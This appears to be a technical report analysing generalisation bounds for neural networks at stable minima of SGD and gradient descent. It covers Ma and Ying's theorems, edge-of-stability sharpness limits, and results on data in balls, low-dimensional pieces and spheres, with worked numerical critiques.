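Ma and Ying stress that this condition is weaker than requiring a good Taylor approximation, because the gradient may change as long as it doesn't become much larger. The condition still excludes some cases that stability allows, in which the gradient does become much larger.

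We can add a third ReLU neuron, with input weights (−4, 2.999) and output weight 100, to the two-neuron network of the previous section, whose training input is (3, 4). The new neuron's input at (3, 4) is −12 + 11.996 = −0.004, so it is switched off, and the output, the trace of 198 and the stable learning rates stay the same. But a change of 0.0008 in the neuron's weights, or in x, switches it on. The parameter gradient then jumps from about 14 to about 500, and the slope with respect to x from 2.83 to about 500. For any ρ above 0.0008, C must be at least 33.

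Ma and Ying did not measure C or ρ in their trained networks, so the value of every bound in this section is known only up to a factor of C or C².

### Theorems 5 and 6

Let W* be an interpolating solution that is k-th order linearly stable for SGD, and let the local smoothness condition hold at every training input. Theorem 5 limits the slope at every x within δ of some training input to

‖∇ₓ f(x)‖₂ₖ ≤ S, where S = (C·‖W₁ᵀ‖₂ₖ/minᵢ‖xᵢ‖₂ₖ)·( (2nw/B)^(1/(2k))·√(2B/η) + 1 ).

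The radius δ can be at most ρ·minᵢ‖xᵢ‖/‖W₁‖. w is the number of parameters, B the batch size and η the learning rate.

Theorem 6 adds the covered condition and three limits. The model and the target g both stay between −M₁ and M₁, and the target's slope never exceeds M₂. Ma and Ying also assume that SGD finds a suitable W* with probability at least 1 − ε₁. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2ε₁ over the training set,

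E (f(x, W*) − g(x))² ≤ 2d·S²·δ² + 2M₂²·δ² + 4M₁²·ε₂.

The first term accounts for the change in the model's output between a new input and its training neighbour, the second for the change in the target, and the third for new inputs with no such neighbour. The failure probability doubles because either the covering or the training may fail.

The proof has four steps.

1. Theorem 2 limits the average of aᵢⱼ^(2k) over the training examples, where aᵢⱼ is the derivative of the output at xᵢ with respect to parameter j. One term of an average of n non-negative numbers is at most n times that average. Adding up all w parameters gives ‖aᵢ‖₂ₖ ≤ (nw/B)^(1/(2k))·√(2B/η) for every i. (Theorem 5 has 2nw where the proof yields nw, a harmless loss.)
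2. Local smoothness and the structure of the first layer extend this limit to the input gradient throughout the ball of radius δ around each xᵢ. This is Theorem 5.
3. If x lies within δ of xᵢ, then f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) because the model interpolates. On the way from xᵢ to x the model changes by at most √d·S·δ and the target by at most M₂δ. The factor √d converts the 2k-norm of the slope into a limit for a step of Euclidean length δ.
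4. Squaring the sum gives at most 2d·S²δ² + 2M₂²δ². A new input outside all the balls has a squared error of at most (2M₁)², and such inputs have probability below ε₂.

The conversion in step 3 needs only a factor of d^((k−1)/(2k)). With 784 pixels, this factor is 1 for k = 1 and about 5.3 for k = 2. Ma and Ying use the larger factor √d, which is 28. At k = 1, this choice alone makes the first term 784 times larger than necessary.

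### How far the premises hold

Many large networks can fit their training data exactly. *Fit without fear* (2021) argues that the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds over most of an overparameterised network's parameter space, meaning that the squared length of the loss gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss. Gradient descent and SGD then converge to a global minimum instead of stalling at a positive loss. In practice, training stops a little short of the minimum. Ma and Ying, for example, ran 100,000 steps to get close to one.

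If the model misses each training label by at most a small amount r, the bound on |f − g| in step 3 rises by only r. The misfit complicates the stability argument more, because the gradients of individual examples no longer vanish at the minimum. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that SGD then keeps moving around the minimum indefinitely, over a distance that shrinks as the learning rate does. They still obtain an exact second-order stability threshold for minima where each example's Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, but Theorem 6 doesn't cover those minima.

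*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) extends a guarantee to near-interpolating parameters by assuming a bound on how fast the output changes with the parameters. The guarantee is for parameters drawn at random from a thin neighbourhood of the interpolating set. SGD doesn't select parameters this way, so the result cannot simply replace the premise in Theorem 6.

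Noise-free labels matter more. If a training label is off by 1 and the model fits it exactly, a small slope makes the model wrong throughout the ball around that input. Noise can also make the premises contradict one another. For example, if two training inputs 0.01 apart have labels 0 and 1, a model that fits both must have a slope of at least 100 somewhere between them. If stability and the smoothness condition together limit the slope there to 20, no solution satisfies all the premises. Either SGD has no stable exact fit or C is larger than assumed.

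As the previous section explained, second-order stability is a fairly natural assumption about the minima SGD finds, while stability at high orders is an additional assumption. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* defines local stability through convergence instead. A minimum is locally stable if, from a set of starting points with positive volume, SGD has a positive probability of staying nearby and converging to a minimum as close as desired. This definition involves no moments, so a minimum can satisfy it without meeting the conditions of Theorem 6 for k = 2.

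The limits on size are mild, because clipping the model's output to the target's range cannot increase its error. A limit on the target's slope is reasonable for a physical quantity, but class labels jump between values. If a gap of width h separates two classes labelled −1 and 1, some function with slope 2/h fits both, so M₂ can be 2/h. If the classes touch, no finite M₂ exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

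### How fast the bound shrinks

*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) uses the standard result that, for n points on an m-dimensional surface, the expected distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as n^(−1/m). Its argument resembles Ma and Ying's but applies to a network's hidden representations. It also assumes limits on the slopes of both the model and the target, whereas Ma and Ying derive the model's limit from training.

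With δ of order n^(−1/m), the first term of Theorem 6 is of order n^(1/k)·δ² = n^(1/k − 2/m), which tends to zero as n grows if m < 2k. Ma and Ying correctly require δ to fall faster than n^(−1/(2k)), but they translate this into the condition m < k, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The condition m < k is the right one if the number of parameters grows in proportion to n, because the factor (nw)^(1/k) is then of order n^(2/k).

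The whole bound vanishes only if ε₂ does too. By the covering argument, ε₂ is at most of order δ^(−m)/n, so δ has to shrink more slowly than n^(−1/m). We can take δ = n^(−a) with a between 1/(2k) and 1/m, which is possible exactly when m < 2k. The constants C, ‖W₁‖ and M₂ must also stay bounded as n grows, and nobody has proved that they do for trained networks.

Second-order stability therefore gives a vanishing bound only for data of dimension 1, 2 or 3. Higher dimensions need higher orders, and near the threshold the bound decreases extremely slowly. The table uses the lowest sufficient k for each dimension and a fixed number of parameters. The last column is for a rule that copies the label of the nearest training input.

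| Intrinsic dimension m | Lowest sufficient k | Growth in n that halves Ma and Ying's first term | Growth in n that halves the nearest-label term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 64 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 6 | about 10⁹ times | 32 times |
| 20 | 11 | about 10³³ times | 1,024 times |

Larger k narrows the difference, and as k goes to infinity the two rates coincide.

### Copying the nearest label

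The nearest-label rule involves no network and no training. If x lies within δ of its nearest training input xᵢ, the rule outputs g(xᵢ), which differs from g(x) by at most M₂δ. Its population error is therefore at most

M₂²·δ² + 4M₁²·ε₂.

Theorem 6 contains both of these terms, with the first doubled, and adds 2d·S²δ², so its guarantee for the trained network is never better than the guarantee for the copying rule, whatever the data, learning rate or order of stability. The network may do far better than the copying rule, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to.

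Under the same assumptions about the target, there is little room for improvement. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) considers a function on the unit interval when we know only its values at q evenly spaced points and that its slope is at most L. No method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times L/q. Two such functions can both be zero at the grid points while, midway between two neighbouring points, one rises to L/(2q) and the other falls to −L/(2q). They give identical training data, so any method is off by at least L/(2q) on one of them. Between grid points, copying the nearest label is never off by more than L/(2q).

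If we know a slope limit M, the safest prediction at x is the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that a function with slope at most M can take there while fitting the data. An exercise in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) asks for a proof that this prediction tends to the nearest-label rule as M grows. (The rule averages the highest and lowest label when several training inputs are equally near.)

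A theorem that explains why networks beat nearest neighbours therefore has to assume more about the target than a limited slope. It could assume, for example, greater smoothness or a structure that networks represent well. Theorem 6 explains only how a trained network can avoid doing much worse than nearest neighbours.

### The size of the bound on FashionMNIST

Ma and Ying's FashionMNIST experiments use n = 5,000, with B = 20 and η = 0.1 as typical settings. Their network has about 890,000 parameters if we assume a single output, as the theorems do. With these values, the main factor in Theorem 5, (2nw/B)^(1/(2k))·√(2B/η), is about 420,000 for k = 1, 2,900 for k = 2 and 54 for k = 10.

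For k = 1, suppose every image has length 10 and C = 1. With the measured ‖W₁‖ of 2.27, the slope limit S is about 96,000. If M₁ = 1, the first term of Theorem 6 stays below the trivial bound of 4 only if δ is less than about 5·10⁻⁷. Changing one pixel of an 8-bit training image by one brightness step already moves it 0.0039 away, so the bound is vacuous for every new image that isn't an exact copy of a training image.

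The much smaller factor for k = 10 overstates the improvement, because the norms of W₁ and x also change with k. For large k, ‖x‖₂ₖ approaches the largest pixel value, at most 1 instead of 10, and ‖W₁ᵀ‖₂ₖ approaches the largest sum of absolute weights from any one pixel. A common default draws the initial first-layer weights uniformly between −1/28 and 1/28, which fits the starting norm of 1.03 that Ma and Ying report. The absolute values of each pixel's 500 weights then sum to about 9. Even before training, the ratio of the weight norm to the input norm, which multiplies the main factor, therefore rises from about 0.1 at k = 1 to about 9 at very large k.

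### A limit without the number of weights

Much of the factor for low k is unnecessary. Theorem 2 tests stability along one parameter at a time, and step 1 of the proof adds up w worst cases that cannot all occur together. Testing along the gradient aᵢ avoids this sum. The following derivation is this report's own, but it uses Ma and Ying's Theorem 1, by which a k-th order stable solution has a matrix Tₖ that never lengthens a k-th moment. Let k be even.

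1. Let u = aᵢ/‖aᵢ‖, and displace the parameters from W* by u. The k-th moment of this displacement is u^⊗k, which has norm 1. By Theorem 1, the norm of Tₖu^⊗k is at most 1, and so is its component along u^⊗k.
2. That component is the average over batches of (1 − t)^k, where t = (η/B) Σ (u·aⱼ)² over the batch. Hence the average of (1 − t)^k is at most 1.
3. For even k every term of this average is non-negative, so we can drop the batches without example i. The remaining batches are a fraction B/n of the total, and their contribution is still at most 1.
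4. In each remaining batch, t is at least s = (η/B)‖aᵢ‖², because (u·aᵢ)² = ‖aᵢ‖² and the other terms are non-negative. If s > 1, then (1 − t)^k ≥ (s − 1)^k, so (B/n)·(s − 1)^k ≤ 1.
5. Therefore s ≤ 1 + (n/B)^(1/k), which also holds when s ≤ 1. In terms of the gradient,

‖aᵢ‖² ≤ (B/η)·( 1 + (n/B)^(1/k) ).

The number of parameters is now absent from the bound, and the left-hand side is the full Euclidean length, which is at least as large as the 2k-norm in Theorem 5. For k = 1 the sharpness limit gives a similar result, because ‖aᵢ‖²/n is at most the sharpness and hence at most 2/η.

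| Order k | Main factor in Theorem 5 (limits the 2k-norm) | Limit on the Euclidean length ‖aᵢ‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420,000 | 316 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 58 |
| 10 | 54 | 23 |
| very large, even | 20 | 20 |

The one-parameter model with squared gradients of 0.2 and 3.8 provides a check on the new limit. For k = 2, the new limit allows stability at w = 1 only for η up to 0.635, compared with 0.743 from Theorem 2 and an exact threshold of 0.552. For k = 4, the three values are 0.576, 0.626 and 0.548. In both cases the new limit is at least as high as the exact threshold, as it must be, and is closer to it than the limit from Theorem 2.

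Mulayoff and Michaeli's necessary condition for second-order stability gives a second check. It implies that the average of ‖aᵢ‖⁴ is at most c times the average of ‖aᵢ‖², with c ≈ 402 here. For each of the other examples, ‖aⱼ‖⁴ − c‖aⱼ‖² is at least −c²/4, so a single ‖aᵢ‖² can be at most (c/2)(1 + √n), about 14,400. The length ‖aᵢ‖ is then at most 120, which is about twice the limit of 58, but this bound doesn't involve w either.

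With the limit of 58, the slope within δ of a training image is at most (2.27/10)·(58 + 1)·C, or about 13.4·C. The factor √d also disappears because all lengths are Euclidean. For labels −1 and 1, always predicting 0 gives a population error of 1. For the bound to be below that, (13.4·C + M₂)·δ must be less than 1, so δ must be under 0.075 even with C = 1. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is 0.0027 per pixel, which is still less than one brightness step. This δ is more than 100,000 times larger than the k = 1 version of Theorem 6 allows, but the bound is still useless for photographs of clothes.

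We can also remove the factor n^(1/k), which arises because Theorem 5 uses the slope at the steepest training point everywhere. If no training input is the nearest one for more than a fraction κ/n of new inputs, the population error depends on the average squared slope instead. This average is at most a constant times the trace, which second-order stability limits to about 2B/η, a bound that does not grow with n. The first term is then of order κ·δ², and for evenly spread data κ grows only like log n. Ma and Ying suggest that known estimates for smooth functions that vanish at scattered points might offer another way to remove n when k is large enough, but they leave this to future work.

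*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* criticises Ma and Ying's bound for suffering from the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the data it needs grow exponentially with the dimension. The paper attributes this mainly to their trace bound, which grows linearly with the number of parameters. That growth is a weakness, but the curse would remain without it. Even without w and n^(1/k), the distance δ shrinks only as n^(−1/m), so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data. The curse comes from relying on nearby training points, and the nearest-label rule suffers from it too.

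### What Theorem 7 certifies

Theorem 7 uses the same slope limit S. For every x within δ of a training input xᵢ,

|f(x, W*) − f(xᵢ, W*)| ≤ √d·S·δ,

as long as δ is at most ρ·minⱼ‖xⱼ‖/‖W₁‖. Ma and Ying don't need the covered condition here, or any limit on the target's slope, because the theorem concerns only the training inputs and their surroundings. It bounds how far an adversary can move the output from a label that the model fits exactly.

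With labels −1 and 1, the output keeps the correct sign as long as it moves by less than 1. In the FashionMNIST example, the slope limit of 13.4·C for k = 2 gives each training image a safe radius of 0.075/C. This holds only if the smoothness condition extends far enough. With ‖W₁‖ = 2.27 and images of length 10, an input radius of 0.075 requires ρ to be at least 0.017. If the condition holds only up to a smaller ρ, the certificate extends only that far, however small the slope is at the image.

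More training data weakens the certificate. For n = 500,000 and otherwise equal constants, the limit on ‖aᵢ‖ rises from 58 to 178, and the safe radius falls to about 0.025/C. SGD draws each example less often when n is larger, so a single example can have a steeper gradient without making the second moment unstable. This weakening is a property of the upper bound, and a real network may well become flatter with more data.

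Robust error, however, concerns new inputs. Suppose a new input x lies at distance δ₀ from xᵢ and an adversary moves it by at most r, to x′. Then x′ is within δ₀ + r of xᵢ. Let S₂ be a limit on the Euclidean slope in that ball, such as 13.4·C. If the smoothness condition covers the ball, three inequalities follow:

- |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ S₂·r, because the line from x to x′ stays inside the ball.
- |f(x′) − g(xᵢ)| ≤ S₂·(δ₀ + r), because the model interpolates at xᵢ.
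- |f(x′) − g(x)| ≤ S₂·(δ₀ + r) + M₂·δ₀, because the target changes by at most M₂δ₀ between xᵢ and x.

Only the last one compares the perturbed output with the correct answer for x. Under the covered condition, with the smoothness condition valid up to radius δ + r, it limits the robust error to

( S₂·(δ + r) + M₂·δ )² + 4M₁²·ε₂.

With r = 0 this is again a bound on the population error. For fixed r > 0, the bound doesn't go to zero as the training inputs fill the space, because the term S₂²r² remains. With C = 1 and r = 0.05, that term is 0.45, nearly half the error of always predicting 0.

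For classification, the second inequality implies that if x has the same label as xᵢ, its prediction is correct and stays correct under every perturbation shorter than 1/S₂ − δ₀. When C = 1, a new image at distance 0.05 from a training image has a certified radius of 0.025, and one further away than 0.075 has none. *A study of the classification of low-dimensional data with supervised manifold learning* uses a similar trade-off without an adversary. If the training outputs are linearly separable with margin above γ and the slope is at most L, it uses neighbourhoods of size γ/(2L), so a smaller slope lets each training point cover a larger region.

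## Data in a ball, on low-dimensional pieces or on a sphere: what stable minima guarantee

Ma and Ying's error bound holds only near training inputs, and only for networks that fit noise-free labels exactly. Another group of theorems uses the stability limit on sharpness to restrict the whole function a network computes, and also covers networks that fit noisy labels imperfectly. Most of these theorems concern full-batch gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks, and the strength of their guarantee depends on the shape of the data.

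### The edge of stability

Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot converge to a minimum with sharpness above 2/η, because it overshoots further with every step. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracks the sharpness during training. The sharpness rose until it passed 2/η, where gradient descent becomes unstable, and then stayed near that value while the loss continued to fall over the long run. After a cut in the learning rate, the sharpness immediately rose again and stopped at the new, higher value of 2/η.

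A network with two weights shows how instability can lower the sharpness. Let f(x) = abx, with the single training example (1, 1) and the loss ½(ab − 1)². Every point with ab = 1 is a minimum, and its sharpness is a² + b². With η = 0.2, the stability limit 2/η is 10. We start at a = 3.5 and b = 0.3, close to a minimum with sharpness 12.3. The error ab − 1 changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude, from 0.05 to −1.97 in eleven steps, while the loss rises from 0.001 to 1.9. But each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so the oscillation brings the two weights closer in magnitude, which lowers the sharpness of the nearby minima. After about fifteen steps the oscillation dies down, and training converges to a minimum with sharpness 6.9.

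Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that deep networks usually end training with sharpness just below the limit of 2/η, whereas matrix factorisation, of which the two-weight network is the smallest case, often ends well below it. They construct a simple function on which gradient descent ends near the limit, and prove this for starting points in a large local region. Researchers are still working on a general explanation, and *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) is one of the latest attempts.

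The theorems in this section use only the final condition, sharpness ≤ 2/η. Some hold for any parameters that satisfy it, whether or not training has converged. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues write in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) that experiments also confirm the condition during the oscillating phase. But Zhu and colleagues describe the sharpness as often above 2/η in that phase, so that claim is too strong and the condition fits the end of training better than the middle.

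### From sharpness to a limit on the function

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, describe how earlier papers used the limit on sharpness to derive a limit on the learned function. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry did this in 2021 for two-layer ReLU networks that take a single input coordinate and fit their data exactly. Nacson and colleagues extended the result to several coordinates in 2023. In 2024 Qiao and colleagues removed the requirement of an exact fit, again for one coordinate, and proved that the generalisation gap vanishes as n grows. They also found an error of order n^(−4/5), which is close to the best possible, on an interval strictly inside the range of the data.

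The network in these papers is

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ·φ(wₖ·x − bₖ) + β,

where φ is the ReLU function. Neuron k is active on one side of a plane with unit normal uₖ = wₖ/‖wₖ‖ and offset tₖ = bₖ/‖wₖ‖. Let pₖ be the share of training inputs on that side, sₖ their average distance from the plane, and cₖ their average position. At an interpolating solution the argument takes three steps.

1. The Hessian is again the average of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ, so the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average parameter gradient.
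2. The average gradient has the entry 1 for β. For neuron k it has the entry ‖wₖ‖·pₖ·sₖ for vₖ, and a block of length |vₖ|·pₖ·√(1 + ‖cₖ‖²) for wₖ and bₖ together.
3. The sum of two squares is at least twice the product, so the sharpness is at least 1 + 2 Σₖ |vₖ|·‖wₖ‖·pₖ²·sₖ·√(1 + ‖cₖ‖²).

The sum in step 3 is a weighted path norm. The ordinary path norm adds up |vₖ|·‖wₖ‖, which measures how sharply the function bends at each neuron's plane. Here each bend has a weight that depends on the training inputs. Stability limits the weighted sum to 1/η − ½. If the network does not fit exactly, the limit rises by (R + 1)·√(2L), where R is the greatest length of an input and L is the training loss, half the mean squared error. (Liang and colleagues use the smaller of the weights for the two sides of the plane, because a ReLU neuron facing the other way differs only by a linear function.)

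The weight includes pₖ², which is 2,500 times smaller for a neuron active on 1% of the inputs than for one active on half of them. The network can therefore still satisfy the limit with a very large bend, as long as few training inputs lie on the active side.

### What SGD adds

With single-example batches, the stability of SGD limits the trace of the Hessian to 2/η, not only its largest eigenvalue. In *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Wu and Su work out how this stronger bound affects generalisation. The difference matters most in diagonal linear networks, which compute a linear function whose coefficients are products of weights.

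In the network f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼxⱼ with |aⱼ| = |bⱼ|, the coefficients are θⱼ = aⱼbⱼ. If the input coordinates are uncorrelated over the training set and each has a mean square of 1, the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are 2|θⱼ|. The sharpness is twice the largest absolute coefficient, and the trace is twice the sum of the absolute coefficients. With η = 0.5, the limit on the sharpness for gradient descent and the limit on the trace for SGD are both 4. Gradient descent can therefore be stable with 1,000 coefficients of size 2, which add up to 2,000, while SGD can be stable only if the sum is at most 2. Unlike a limit on the largest coefficient, a limit on the sum controls how well a linear model can fit noise in high dimensions. Wu and Su prove an approximate version of this correspondence and conclude that, in these networks, stable minima of SGD generalise but those of gradient descent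 may not.

They also obtain a limit, which applies before training converges, on the Frobenius norm of the average of aᵢaᵢᵀ (the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries). If this norm exceeds a constant divided by η in a region of low loss, SGD leaves the region exponentially fast. The constant depends on how well the random part of SGD's steps lines up with the directions of high curvature.

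For two-layer ReLU networks, Wu and Su find less difference between gradient descent and SGD. Each of the three measures, the largest eigenvalue, the Frobenius norm and the trace, limits the ordinary path norm to order 1/η. Stable minima of both methods therefore generalise in high dimensions too. The neurons' offsets, which matter most for data on a sphere, explain the apparent contradiction with the loophole above.

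### Uniform data in a ball

In their June 2025 paper, Liang and colleagues study inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball in d dimensions. A neuron with offset t close to 1 is active only in a thin cap at the surface. The cap has height 1 − t and a base radius of order √(1 − t), so it holds a share of the data of order (1 − t)^((d+1)/2). The weight has as factors the square of this share and the average distance from the plane, which is of order 1 − t, so the weight is of order (1 − t)^(d+2). In ten dimensions, halving the distance to the surface reduces the weight by a factor of 4,096.

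The region near the surface also holds most of the data. In ten dimensions, 65% of a unit ball's volume lies within 0.1 of the surface. Stability thus restricts the network least where most new inputs fall.

Their main theorem allows any bounded labels, including noisy ones. With high probability, the generalisation gap of every stable network is at most of order

(1/η − ½ + 4M)^(d/(d²+4d+3)) · M^(3(d+2)/(d+3)) · n^(−1/(2d+2)),

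where M caps the outputs and labels, and the order hides logarithms and constants that may depend on d. The learning rate hardly affects this bound in high dimensions. For d = 10 the first exponent is about 0.07, so a learning rate ten times as high lowers the bound by at most 15%.

The proof cuts off an outer shell of thickness ε. Inside the remaining ball, every neuron that bends the function has a weight of at least order ε^(d+2), so the ordinary path norm there is at most of order ε^(−(d+2)). Known results then bound the gap in the interior by order ε^(−d(d+2)/(2d+3))·n^(−(d+3)/(4d+6)). For the shell, the proof uses only its probability, which is of order ε. The two contributions have the same order when ε = n^(−1/(2d+2)).

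With a million examples in ten dimensions, this gives ε ≈ 0.53. A shell that thick contains 99.95% of the ball's volume, so the proof discards almost all the data. It would take about 10²⁶ examples for the shell to contain less than half the volume. The bound shows that the gap vanishes as the number of examples grows, but it is of no practical use in ten dimensions.

To prove the lower bound, Liang and colleagues use the loophole by placing neurons in many separate caps of height h, with each neuron's output rising to 1 at the surface.

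1. Such a neuron needs a slope of 1/h, and its weight is of order h^(d+2), so it adds only about h^(d+1) to the weighted path norm.
2. The surface has room for about h^(−(d−1)/2) separate caps. Even together, their neurons use a tiny part of the allowance.
3. If each cap may point up or down, two typical patterns differ by a mean squared amount of order h.
4. Each cap holds a share h^((d+1)/2) of the inputs. If n·h^((d+1)/2) is about 1, a cap contains about one noisy example, which is too little to reveal its direction.

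Solving for h shows that any estimation method has an error of at least order n^(−2/(d+1)) for some target in this class. The worst gap among stable networks is also at least of this order, even if a better estimate replaces the training error. Earlier work gives a gap of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension for networks with low norms, which weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) encourages.

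### How much data halves each bound

Halving a bound that shrinks as n^(−1/q) takes 2^q times as much data. The table includes the October 2025 results for other shapes of data, which the next sections explain. All figures omit logarithmic factors.

| Data | Upper bound: growth in n | Lower bound: growth in n |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform ball, d = 2 | 64 times | 2.8 times |
| Uniform ball, d = 5 | 4,096 times | 8 times |
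| Uniform ball, d = 10 | 2²², about 4.2 million times | 45 times |
| Uniform ball, d = 20 | 2⁴², about 4 × 10¹² times | about 1,450 times |
| Radial family, d = 10, mass near the centre (α = 5) | about 830 times | 3.7 times |
| Radial family, d = 10, mass near the surface (α = 0.1) | about 10⁶¹ times | about 7 × 10¹³ times |
| Mixture of 2-dimensional balls, main term | 2⁸ = 256 times | – |
| Uniform ball, low-norm networks, any d | 16 times | – |

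For the uniform ball, both bounds imply that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with d, so the worst stable network does suffer from the curse of dimensionality, but how severely is still an open question. In ten dimensions, halving the worst gap might take anywhere from 45 to four million times as much data.

The comparison with weight decay is also incomplete. The lower bound for stable networks, n^(−2/(d+1)), shrinks more slowly than the n^(−1/4) rate for low-norm networks only when d is above 7. In up to seven dimensions, the theorems leave open the possibility that stable networks do as well as low-norm ones. In every dimension, the theorems concern the worst stable network, and gradient descent might find a better one.

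### What the experiments measured

Liang and colleagues therefore trained networks to see which kind gradient descent finds. The target was linear, f₀(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ = 1, and the labels had noise of variance 1. Training sets had n = 32 to 512 examples in one to five dimensions, and each network had four times as many neurons as examples. With η = 0.2 and no weight decay, the error fell more slowly with n as the dimension grew. In five dimensions it shrank roughly as n^(−0.1), so halving it would take about a thousand times as much data. With weight decay and η = 0.01, the error shrank faster than n^(−0.5).

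The theory's upper bound on the error at the training inputs shrinks at the rate n^(−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)), which is n^(−0.096) in five dimensions. The measured slope is close to this exponent, but it comes from only five small sample sizes and one target, so it is weak evidence that the rate is right.

Another experiment concerned individual neurons in a network of 2,048, trained on 512 examples in ten dimensions. With η = 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness oscillated around 2/η ≈ 2.2. The neurons became active on at most about 10% of the data, but their weights stayed large, as in the lower-bound construction. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering. The reported mean squared error was 1.105, compared with 0.055 for a network trained with weight decay and η = 0.01.

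The paper calls both figures training errors. They make sense as the mean squared distance from the noise-free target at the training inputs, which is how the October paper defines its "true MSE". A network that memorises the noise differs from the target by exactly that noise, whose mean square over 512 examples is 1 give or take 0.06. The figures cannot be errors on the noisy labels, because a network that had memorised those labels would then have an error near 0 and one that had ignored the noise an error near 1, the reverse of what the paper reports. Neither figure is an error on new inputs.

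The 0.055 is also less impressive when compared with simple baselines. A network that always outputs 0 would score 0.083, because w·x has a mean square of 1/12 in a ten-dimensional unit ball, and ordinary least squares would score about 0.02. The network with weight decay avoided fitting the noise but may have learned little of the target. The two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

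Further runs in five dimensions varied the learning rate without weight decay. At higher rates, more neurons were active on only a small part of the data, and the neurons that were still active had larger weights. A high learning rate, which is a source of smoothness in the stability argument, can therefore push the network towards the loophole.

### Deep and shallow data

The October paper by Liang and colleagues replaces distance from the surface with half-space depth, which applies to any distribution. The depth of a point x is the smallest share of the data on one side of a plane through x. The centre of a symmetric cloud has depth about ½. A training input that some plane separates from all the others has depth 1/n.

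If a neuron's plane passes through a point of depth T, at least a share T of the data lies on each side. Its weight then has a positive lower bound, so stability limits the bend. As in the ball, the bound on the generalisation gap therefore treats shallow and deep points separately. For any T, the gap is at most of the order of the probability of points shallower than T, plus a term for the deeper region that shrinks as n grows. In the paper's terms, data are easy to shatter when most of the probability lies at shallow points.

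In one family of radial distributions, the direction of x is uniform and the probability that x lies within ε of the unit sphere is ε^α. Most of the data therefore lies near the surface when α is small and near the centre when α is large. The lower bound is of order n^(−2α/(d−1+2α)), which at α = 1 equals the rate for the uniform ball. The upper bound is of order n^(−α/(2d+4α)) for α below 3d/(2d − 3) and n^(−α(d+3)/(2(d²+4αd+3α))) above it.

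The lower bounds match the upper bounds only in direction, although Liang and colleagues describe them as matching in the introduction. At α = 1 and d = 10, the exponent is 2/11 in the lower bound and 1/24 in the upper bound. Liang and colleagues attribute the looseness of their upper bounds to the proof, which picks a single depth T, assumes the worst for all shallower points, and treats every deeper point as if it were at depth T.

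For low-dimensional pieces the result is more encouraging. Suppose the inputs come from J unit balls, each of dimension m and each in its own flat subspace of the d-dimensional space. The gap of every stable network is then at most of order

J^(4/m)·n^(−1/(2m+4)) + J/√n,

apart from factors that depend on M, η and possibly d. The rate depends on m because, on one of the pieces, a neuron responds only to the part of its weight vector that lies along that piece. On a line, for instance, a neuron of any orientation can add only a single kink.

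The number of pieces, J, weakens the bound more than the paper's phrase "at most polynomial" suggests. For 20 lines, J^(4/m) is 20⁴ = 160,000, while n^(−1/6) halves only when n grows 64-fold. With M = 1 and every hidden constant equal to 1, the bound is vacuous until n reaches about 10²⁹.

Gradient descent did much better than this in the experiments, which used networks of 1,000 neurons with η = 0.4 and 20,000 passes over the data. On 20 lines, the error shrank at nearly the same rate in 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions. Within the radial family in five dimensions, it shrank faster for larger α. As before, the error is the distance from the noise-free target at the training inputs.

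Liang and colleagues also compared MNIST images with Gaussian inputs, using 30,000 examples and the same target function for both. The network soon fitted the noisy labels of the Gaussian inputs but did not fit those of the MNIST images for tens of thousands of steps. On MNIST, its errors were larger for images of low depth. MNIST images do not lie exactly on flat pieces, so the theorem does not cover them, but the result suggests that approximate low-dimensional structure also helps.

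### Why a sphere allows memorisation

When the data lie on a sphere, a plane can separate any training input from all the others. Liang and colleagues use this to build a stable network that memorises every label.

1. Give each training input xₖ its own neuron, active at xₖ and at no other training input.
2. Scale the neuron so that its output at xₖ is |yₖ|, and set its output weight to 1 or −1 according to the sign of the label. The network now fits every label.
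3. At xₖ, the gradient with respect to this neuron's weights has squared length yₖ² + 2, because the output weight contributes yₖ² and the input weights and offset contribute 1 each.
4. Different training inputs use different neurons, so these gradients are perpendicular. Without the output bias β, the sharpness is the largest of the values (yₖ² + 2)/n. With β, it is larger by at most 1.

If the labels are −1 and 1, the sharpness is at most 1 + 3/n, so gradient descent is stable at this network for almost any learning rate below 2. The construction also works for random labels, so no bound that relies on stability alone can guarantee a small generalisation gap for data on a sphere.

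The memorising network can also be stable under SGD, although SGD's limit on the learning rate is stricter. Without β, a step on example k multiplies the displacement along that example's gradient by 1 − 3η and leaves the displacement in all perpendicular directions unchanged. The network is therefore stable for single-example SGD at every learning rate up to ⅔. Requiring the higher moments to be stable does not exclude it either, because all the factors lie between −1 and 1.

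The construction needs the offsets bₖ to let a stable network memorise all its data on a sphere. Without them, every neuron's plane passes through the centre of the sphere. When there are many more examples than dimensions, such a plane leaves close to half of the data on each side, so no neuron can pick out a single input. Liang and colleagues note that, without offsets, the generalisation gap of stable networks shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) for uniform data on the sphere, which agrees with Wu and Su's rates.

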